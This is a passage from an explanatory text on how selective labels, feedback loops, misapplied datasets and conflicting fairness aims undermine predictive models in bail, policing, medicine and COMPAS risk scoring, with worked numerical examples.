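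The 25 and 42 per cent figures need a stronger assumption, because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar recorded characteristics, which is not true in the tattoo example. The researchers report similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see and the data omitted, so the model probably ranks defendants better than judges do. The size of the gain is less certain, and it depends on judges following the model.

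Judges may also care about things other than missed hearings, such as violence or racial disparities. The team found that using the model could reduce every category of crime they examined, as well as the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan used the same 758,027 decisions to test whether the judges' choices were consistent with expected utility maximisation, which means weighing risks by their likelihood and importance. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that at least 32 per cent of the judges made choices that were inconsistent with it. Passing the test is weak evidence of good judgement, so the result does not show that the other judges predicted well.

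The simplest way to get the missing labels would be to release a random sample of the defendants whom judges would otherwise jail. Few courts would agree to this for people they consider dangerous, though it might be acceptable for borderline cases. Random sampling is easier in medicine, where a hospital could offer a harmless test to randomly chosen patients whom doctors would not normally test.

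### Measuring discrimination without the missing outcomes

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether judges discriminate. Suppose judges release 80 of 100 White defendants, of whom 12 miss court, and 70 of 100 Black defendants, of whom 10 miss court. To find out whether judges treat equally reliable people differently, a researcher needs to know how many people in each group would attend court if released, including those the judges jailed.

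If 80 people in each group would attend court, judges released 68 of those 80 White defendants (85 per cent) and 60 of those 80 Black defendants (75 per cent). If only 75 of the Black defendants would attend, judges released 60 of those 75 (80 per cent), and the gap is half as large. The result depends on one unknown number for each group, its average risk of missing court.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimate defendants' average risk of missing court from differences between judges. If one judge released everybody, the share of her White defendants who missed court would equal the average risk for White defendants. No such judge exists, so the researchers extrapolate. In a simple version, judges who release 60 per cent of White defendants might find that 10 per cent of those released miss court, while for judges who release 80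 per cent the figure might be 15 per cent. A straight line through those points would give 20 per cent for a judge who releases everyone.

In New York City, this approach attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants to disparate impact, meaning unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. The method doesn't require a record of everything the judges saw. It is weakest where it extrapolates beyond the most lenient judges, because the people whom even those judges jail may be far riskier than the trend suggests. More cases from very lenient judges would shorten the extrapolation.

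The same three economists later extended the method to algorithms. For each race, they also extrapolate how closely misconduct varies with the algorithm's recommendation. This lets them check whether the algorithm would treat equally reliable Black and White defendants differently, without specifying how judges make decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer related techniques by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which give existing ways of evaluating a system under selective labels a more rigorous statistical basis.

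### Patrols that create their own evidence

Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur and send officers there. Officers then record the crimes they find, and the software learns from those records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyse a simple version of this process with one officer and two districts. Each day the officer chooses a district at random, with probability equal to its share of past recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime, it goes into the record.

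Let the chance of finding a crime on a visit be 10 per cent in district A and 11 per cent in district B. A fair allocation would send the officer to B on about 52.4 per cent of days, since 11/(10 + 11) = 0.524. If *s* is B's current share of the records, its expected share of new records is

11*s* / (11*s* + 10(1 − *s*))

When *s* is 50 per cent, B supplies 52.4 per cent of the new records, which matches its share of crime. But this raises *s*, so the officer visits B more often. When *s* reaches 60 per cent, B supplies 62.3 per cent of new records, and when it reaches 90 per cent, B supplies 90.8 per cent. B's share of new records is always above *s*, so *s* keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer will eventually spend all his time in B, though it has only slightly more crime.

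If the districts have equal crime rates, no one can learn this from the records. The long-run split of recorded crime depends on the starting records and on chance early on. When each district starts with one recorded crime, every possible split is equally likely.

Ensign and colleagues built on a simulation of PredPol, a widely used commercial program, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac published in 2016. Lum and Isaac gave the program drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. As the program learned from newly discovered crimes, it kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods and its predictions moved further from the estimated rate of drug use. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) notes that these neighbourhoods were predominantly Black.

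Using the same Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the area with more incidents, but the simulated process eventually sent 100 per cent there.

In reality, residents also report crimes, and those reports do not depend on where the officer went that day. When reports and discoveries counted equally, the allocation was still wrong, but much closer to correct. The paper's equations imply that about 60 per cent of patrols would go to the busier area, which is close to the right figure. A runaway loop is therefore most likely for offences that police mainly discover themselves, such as drug use, and less likely for burglary, which victims often report.

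The researchers also propose a correction. If officers visit district A on 90 per cent of days and B on 10 per cent, the software should discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those in B. If officers find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to either district, 100 days of patrols would yield nine crimes in A and one in B, and an average of 0.9 from each would remain. In simulations, this kept the allocation close to the true crime rates. When the team applied it to PredPol without changing the program, the predictions still fluctuated, but around the correct split.

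This correction works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and residents report it at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports vary by area and type of crime. Their model also ignores deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled district will produce fewer records, which could slow or stop the loop. These results come from models and simulations, so they show how a loop can arise, not how often one has.

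Sending some patrols to randomly chosen districts would provide records that do not depend on the software's earlier predictions. So would surveying residents about crimes against them, though this would help less with drug use, for which Lum and Isaac had to rely on health data.

### Medical predictions that worsen the outcome

A feedback loop in medicine can make a harmful model look better than before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour is growing, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumours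 respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these invented numbers surviving for six months:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 (treated) | 60 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 (treated) | 20 (untreated) |

Because of the model, 20 patients have lost their chance of surviving for six months. Yet its AUC has risen from 0.60 to about 0.71, because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

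van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting. The hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the outcomes change, the effect on patients then follows from the direction in which the AUC moves:

| Earlier practice | Patients treated under the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
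| Treat everyone | Those with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Those with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

A falling AUC can therefore be a good sign. If doctors give a new drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack and it works, those patients will have fewer heart attacks, and the model's predictions will separate them less well from everyone else. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would give up a real benefit.

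In simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even without unusually large treatment effects, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The radiotherapy case is therefore of practical concern, but real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the paper's rules do not cover more complicated practices.

A calibration check, by contrast, would reveal a change in the invented example, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has not affected outcomes, either because no patient's treatment changed or because it changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. But the check does not show what caused the error, and a common response is to retrain the model on recent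 patients. The retrained model would correctly predict 20 per cent survival, pass the calibration check and give the hospital even more reason to withhold treatment.

A similar loop could hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that excludes patients from ECMO if their predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Some patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant fall below that limit. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would have no recent cases to learn this from.

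With coma patients, the loop can exist before anyone builds a model. Doctors who predict a poor outcome may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses how this affects medical knowledge, since a wrong prediction ends up looking correct. A model trained on such records could be well calibrated before and after its introduction and still repeat the doctors' mistakes. This is compatible with van Amsterdam's proof, which compares the model with earlier practice but does not assess whether that practice was right.

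*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. This leaves less data, and those patients may differ from the rest because their doctors may have seen signs of recovery that the records omit.

In their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues object that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring approved models concentrates on predictive performance. Comparing patients' survival before and after a model's introduction would be better, but other changes in care could distort the result. They recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. In the invented radiotherapy example, 50 per cent of patients would survive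 for six months under doctors without the model, and 40 per cent under doctors who followed it.

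## Datasets used outside the setting they were collected for

Even a dataset that covers the right people and labels them correctly can produce a bad model if it is misapplied, meaning that it is adequate for one purpose, population or workflow but used for another. Inspecting the data alone cannot reveal this fault. For example, a collection of children's chest X-rays may be excellent for training a model to detect childhood pneumonia but useless as a comparison group for adults with COVID-19.

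### Three kinds of distribution shift

A new setting can change any of four probability distributions. Let *x* be the facts a model receives about a patient, and *y* be whether the patient has the disease. P(*x*) describes which kinds of patient turn up, and P(*y*) describes how common the disease is. P(*y* given *x*) is the chance of disease in a patient with those facts, and P(*x* given *y*) describes how those facts are distributed among patients with the disease and among patients without it.

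| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (in the inputs) | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | A stroke model built on people in their fifties moves to a clinic where most patients are over 80. People of the same age and blood pressure run the same risk in both places. |
| Label shift (in how common the outcome is) | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | A pneumonia detector built on winter patients stays in use in summer. Fewer patients have pneumonia, but those who do look the same on an X-ray. |
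| Concept shift (in the relation between input and outcome) | P(*y* given *x*) | P(*x*), in the simplest case | Loss of smell usually pointed to a cold or a sinus problem before 2020, and then became a strong sign of COVID-19. |

Label shift also changes P(*y* given *x*), because a cough is less likely to mean pneumonia when pneumonia is rare. Concept shift therefore refers only to changes in P(*y* given *x*) that are not caused by a change in how common the disease is.

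Each kind of shift needs a different correction. For covariate shift, a developer can give more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones, but this fails if, for example, many of the new patients are over 80 and almost none of the training patients are. Label shift needs only an adjustment for the new disease rate. Concept shift needs new labelled cases, because the old ones reflect a relation that no longer holds.

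In practice, using a dataset in a new setting often involves all three changes at once. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that 71 per cent of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained on the same 768 records, collected from Pima women in Arizona in the late 1980s. If a model trained on these records were used for men in a European city today, the patients and the rate of diabetes would be different, and the links between risk factors and disease probably would be too. The paper cites a fall in AUC of 0.06 to 0.11 when models built on such narrow groups were applied to real-world populations.

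### What a rarer disease does to a good test

Suppose a test has 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). A specialist hospital, where 20 per cent of patients have the disease, and a screening clinic, where 2 per cent have it, each use the test on 1,000 people.

| | Specialist hospital | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
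| Sick people flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Flagged people who are sick | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

The test is equally good at both sites, but a positive result at the clinic is usually a false alarm. In general, if *p* is the share of people with the disease,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

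A model that states a probability has the same problem, and if the only change is label shift, the clinic can correct it without retraining:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new setting / odds of disease in the training data)

If the hospital's model gives a patient a 50 per cent risk, the patient's odds of disease are 1. The overall odds of disease are 0.25 at the hospital and about 0.02 at the clinic, so the patient's odds at the clinic are lower in the same proportion, at about 0.08, which is a risk of 7.5 per cent.

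However, a test's sensitivity and specificity can change when it is used in a new setting. Disease is often earlier and milder in people at a screening clinic, which makes it harder to detect, so the real result may be worse than calculated here.

### Convenient public data

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers built models with whatever images they could find. For *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose the disease or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers, examined in detail the 62 that passed their quality screening, and judged none of the models in those 62 fit for clinical use.

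Many developers of models for detecting COVID-19 took their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, often without mentioning the children's ages. These images were suitable for the study that first used them, but the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could score very well by telling adults from children, a shortcut like using hospital markers to identify where an X-ray came from.

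Roberts and colleagues also describe "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine several existing collections and are released under a new name. A developer who trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another may not realise that the two share images. The model then appears to work in a new setting, although its training data included some of the test patients.

Data from the right kind of patient can still be used for the wrong purpose. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, examined 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Sixty used a public dataset of 400 cases or a direct copy of it, and ten used other public benchmarks. All 70 models detected or classified existing disease rather than predicting future disease, which requires data that follow people over time. A hospital that used one of these models to find healthy people at risk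 would be relying on training data unsuited to that task.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that uses a hospital's records to warn staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. It developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

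*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, about 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. The model still offered some help, because it flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

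Only 12 per cent of alerts were correct partly because sepsis is rare. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about a third of alerts would be correct in a ward where 20 per cent of patients had sepsis. Rarity cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on how common the disease is. Different patients or a different definition of sepsis could have lowered it. Epic objected that the test had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the cut-off would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC.

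In a later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a blood culture, which doctors use to look for infection. Much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Relying on those signs may be acceptable for describing past patients, but a warning system is supposed to alert doctors before they suspect sepsis.

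Epic had revised the model by then. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on orders for antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, which implies that using one set of weights for every hospital was a mistake. These changes address the main criticisms, so the 2021 figures should not be used to judge the current version.

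### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can classify its inputs correctly and still not fit the workflow it is used in. Google built a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. On archived photographs, it performed about as well as specialists. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses had previously sent the photographs to an eye doctor and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer, which the system could give in minutes.

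In the first six months, the system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images because they fell below its quality standard. Some clinics had no room they could darken, which made it hard to take a clear picture of the retina. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected slightly blurred photographs that they thought they could read themselves. The system advised patients with rejected images to see a specialist, which for some meant a long journey and a day off work. Uploads could also take more than a minute on a slow connection while other patients waited.

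Rejecting unreadable images was a cautious choice, and guessing at their grades would probably have been worse. But tests on archived photographs had measured only how well the system graded the images it accepted, and a clinic also needs to know how many patients will leave without a grade.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports better results from a later test of the system on more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The system's sensitivity was about 91 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the retina specialists who reviewed the images, and its specificity was nearly the same as theirs. This suggests that the model's ability to detect retinopathy transferred to Thailand, and that the early difficulties came largely from equipment, rooms and referral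 rules.

### Patient records of unknown origin

A hospital can compare its own patients with those in a training set only if it knows who the patients in the training set were. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets from Kaggle, a website where users share data. One is presented as data on stroke patients and the other as data on people with diabetes. Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how it was collected. Both scored 0 out of 9 on the data provenance items of TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where the study was based.

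The data also look odd. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes thousands of duplicated observations and very few missing values, which is unusual because real patients skip appointments and tests. ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel* reports that the diabetes file contains only 18 different blood-sugar values for a supposed 100,000 people. The person who uploaded the stroke file said the source was confidential, and the uploader of the diabetes file declined to name a source, citing privacy. This doesn't prove that somebody invented the records, but Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify them and that they should not be used to inform research or practice.

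Researchers had already used the stroke and diabetes datasets in 125 published prediction studies. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67 per cent of the stroke papers and 80 per cent of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Eleven models became tools with a user interface, and two stroke calculators were still online in July 2026.

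Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three more models had reached clinical practice. According to Retraction Watch, one paper said that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, a second that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third that its authors were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. These are the developers' own claims and do not show how many patients the models affected. Exame's *Modelos de IA para doenças podem ter sido treinados com dados incertos* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a wrong diagnosis. A medical device patent held by two Californian universities cites another of the models, though the device may not rely on it.

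Journals have slowly begun to retract such papers. According to *Retraction Note* (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the editors of *Scientific Reports* retracted one stroke paper on 13 April 2026 because its authors could not supply further information about the origin or accuracy of the data. All its authors disagreed with the retraction. Another paper was retracted that month for the same reason, and two of its authors agreed while three did not, according to *Retraction Note* (El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues, 2026). By 10 July, seven papers had been retracted, QUT reports.

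Some researchers defend their use of the data. When critics raised the problem online, a researcher whose paper was retracted on 13 April replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same dataset, which shows only that the dataset is popular. M. Karpagam, a computer engineer in India, made a better argument, telling journalists that developers often use public data to try out algorithms without intending to draw clinical conclusions. *Scientific Reports* retracted Karpagam's paper in June (Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction Note*). Kaggle's spokesperson likewise told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are legitimate for benchmarking and development, though not as primary evidence for medical decisions.

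A made-up dataset can show that a program runs, but not which algorithm best predicts strokes, because the ranking depends on whatever rule generated the data. Most of the papers also made recommendations for practice, so the defence does not fit them well.

The models' results have also spread through 86 review articles, which study co-author Adrian Barnett calls a kind of laundering. Readers of a review seldom go back to check the data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a 2024 review, included ten studies that used data from Kaggle, though not necessarily this file, and three that used electronic health records.

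### COMPAS from case planning to sentencing

Northpointe built COMPAS mainly to help corrections agencies decide how closely to supervise offenders and what treatment to offer them. ProPublica's 2016 investigation describes how a Wisconsin judge used it to sentence Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's high COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and sent him to state prison for two years. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term by six months and said he would probably have given 18 months without COMPAS.

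The score's accuracy might be identical in both uses, and the move would still matter, because the cost of a mistake changes. Suppose an official should act on a person's risk, *p*, only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If acting brings a benefit *B* when the person would have reoffended and does harm *C* when the person would not, the official should act when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

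For a place on a treatment course, the benefit might be four times the harm, so the cut-off is 20 per cent. For a longer prison term, a judge might reverse that ratio, which makes the cut-off 80 per cent. Someone with a 40 per cent risk should then get the course but not the extra prison time. If the label "high risk" was chosen with treatment in mind, the judge can't tell from it whether someone is above the second cut-off.

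In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may not rely on a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. But they may consider one when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, when judging whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and when setting conditions of probation. Even then, the score may not be decisive, and the judge has to give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

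The warnings that the court required tell judges that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside knows how it weighs the factors;
- the score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- some studies had questioned whether it classes too many minority offenders as high risk;
- users must keep monitoring the tool and updating its comparison group as populations change;
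- its makers developed it for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate because a judge who decides that a defendant cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually send that person to prison. Judges learn from the warnings that the setting has changed, but not how to adjust for it. A judge who learns that nobody has validated the score in Wisconsin still does not know whether an 8 is too high or too low.

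### COMPAS as a benchmark

ProPublica had published records of defendants whom COMPAS scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Computer scientists then put these records to yet another use as a benchmark, a shared dataset for comparing methods of making predictions fairer. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calls it perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, and found that researchers had used it without checking for errors.

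ProPublica made a substantial error in preparing its data to study rearrest within two years. It dropped people who had not been rearrested unless it had followed them for two years, but it did not apply the same rule to people who had been rearrested. Suppose ProPublica had followed 100 defendants for two years, of whom 40 were rearrested, and another 100 for one year, of whom 20 were rearrested. The two-year rate in the first group is 40 per cent. Adding only the 20 rearrested people from the second group raises the rate to 60 out of 120, or 50 per cent.

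Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, advise against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists their concerns about the data. Besides having proxy labels and selective labels, it may record race incorrectly and contain other features that carry racial bias. A method that equalises errors on arrest labels could leave them unequal for actual offending. As *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) summarises their argument, results presented without context could also mislead the wider debate on criminal justice.

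*Beyond Incompatibility* accepts these objections but still uses the data. Its method improves on one that other researchers had tested on COMPAS, so it presents the results only as a technical comparison and warns that no reliable ground truth exists. Using the data this way is reasonable for checking one calculation against another, but the results would not support advice to a court.

Even technical comparisons on COMPAS can be unreliable. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that most studies look at a few individual models, whose error rates for different groups can vary radically with chance in training. Averaging many models reduced the gap in false positive rates between groups to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, far below what much of the literature reports. Some of the unfairness that new methods are reported to remove may therefore come from the choice of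 a single model.

### Checking the fit before use

The most direct remedy is local validation, in which the hospital or court runs the tool on its own recent cases, without acting on the output, and compares the predictions with what happened. This would have shown the Epic model's low AUC before the model issued any alerts. But small institutions may not have enough cases. Measuring a sensitivity of about 33 per cent to within 5 points either way requires roughly 340 patients with sepsis, or some 5,100 hospital stays at Michigan's rate. A local test also relies on the outcomes recorded locally, so validating a score against arrests doesn't show how well it predicts unrecorded crime.

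Developers often leave out information that would help others judge whether the data suit the setting where a model will be used. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 review, found that 16 of 36 studies described how their training and evaluation data differed. *The enemies of reliable and useful clinical prediction models* (2026) calls for fewer but better models and more funding for validation. This seems sensible, given that over a hundred teams have built models on two questionable datasets.

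Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a standard form of dataset documentation in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, whom it covers, how they collected and cleaned it, and which tasks it should not be used for. A datasheet for the children's X-rays would have stated the patients' ages prominently. But researchers may not read the documentation. Retraction Watch reports that researchers trained a diagnostic model on a Kaggle collection of supposed stroke patients' faces, even though it was labelled as being for educational purposes. The images included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo and people with Bell's palsy, a different condition.

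In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) describes finding three papers that claimed to test lie detection from brain recordings using a dataset she had published, although that dataset contains no brain recordings.

Journals can enforce provenance rules because researchers want to publish. Gibson and colleagues recommend that journals and data repositories make provenance reporting mandatory. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) discusses a stronger proposal. More than 90 papers had used unverified pictures of children, gathered from autism-related websites, to train autism detectors. Under the proposal, medical experts would collect the data, an outside service would certify the data, and journals would refuse papers that used anything else. This would stop the worst cases but could also exclude useful open collections, such as those of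 rare skin diseases. A certificate of origin also does not establish that data suit a new purpose, since the kidney dataset, for example, could be genuine and still contain no future outcomes.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act turns several of these ideas into legal duties for makers of high-risk systems. Makers must track where their data came from and, for personal data, why they were first collected. They must state what the data are supposed to measure and look for gaps and likely biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The article also addresses misapplication directly by requiring that the data reflect the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system.

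In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as law enforcement and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety law, including many medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, Article 10 will apply to a company that sells a system, but not to an academic who publishes a model built on a Kaggle file, unless someone puts that model into service in the EU.

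## Conflicting aims in criminal risk scores

A company could meet every requirement of Article 10 and still sell a risk score that disappoints its designers, because designers can want things that no score can deliver together. Defining misalignment as a departure from what the designers intended assumes that they intended one thing. But a county that buys a risk score may want "high risk" to mean the same chance of rearrest for Black and White defendants. It may also want defendants who will not be rearrested to have the same chance of being wrongly labeled high risk, whatever their race. If one group has a higher rearrest rate, a score can achieve both aims only by missing a larger share of that group's future arrests.

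### The dispute over COMPAS

The argument about whether COMPAS is fair to Black defendants is essentially a disagreement about these aims. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the analysis behind the 2016 investigation. The journalists obtained scores for all 18,610 people whom COMPAS had assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth and looked for a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. Their error tables cover 7,214 defendants and count any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of rearrest.

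| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, White defendants were more likely to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

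Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for Black and White defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that the company found that about the same share of flagged people in each group went on to reoffend. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also well calibrated by race. ProPublica's figures support this defence, since 63 per cent of the flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of the flagged White defendants were arrested again.

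Some critics of ProPublica's method also argued that a score of 5 is too low to count as a prediction of rearrest. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly flagged. The gap might also arise because Black defendants in the data had other characteristics that raise a score, such as a longer criminal record. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. Her adjustment left out the interview answers that COMPAS also uses, so the remaining gap does not show that the tool responds to race itself.

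The data also had faults. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that about 4 per cent matched a defendant to the wrong criminal record. The mistake that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* identified in the two-year sample was more serious, because it inflated the base rates and the positive predictive values. But it could not have created ProPublica's central finding, the gap in false positive rates, because those rates count only people with no new arrest, and ProPublica had followed all of them for the full two years.

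COMPAS failed Northpointe's kind of test when ProPublica compared men with women. About 61 per cent of the men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 48 per cent of the women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Using a separate version is a practical remedy for this failure, but the racial gap in error rates is much harder to remove.

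### Why equal predictive value leads to unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's finding and ProPublica's are connected by simple arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people, *pN* will have a new arrest, and the tool flags all of them except the share it misses:

correctly flagged people = *pN* × (1 − FNR)

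Among everyone the tool flags, the share with a new arrest is PPV and the share without one is 1 − PPV. So for each correctly flagged person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people:

wrongly flagged people = *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest, which gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

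Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the groups have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

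The tool is equally predictive for both groups and misses the same share of future arrests in each. Yet among people who are not later arrested, it flags those in group A at more than twice the rate of those in group B. This can happen even if the formula doesn't include race.

A developer can choose which measure is unequal between groups. If the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County were lowered to the White rate, with the PPV fixed at the White figure of 59 per cent, COMPAS would miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, instead of 28 per cent. Alternatively, the developer could let the PPVs differ by using a separate cut-off for each group. If groups A and B both had a false positive rate of 30 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent, 67 per cent of the flagged people in group A would have a new arrest, compared with 46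 per cent in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the same label more seriously for group A than for group B.

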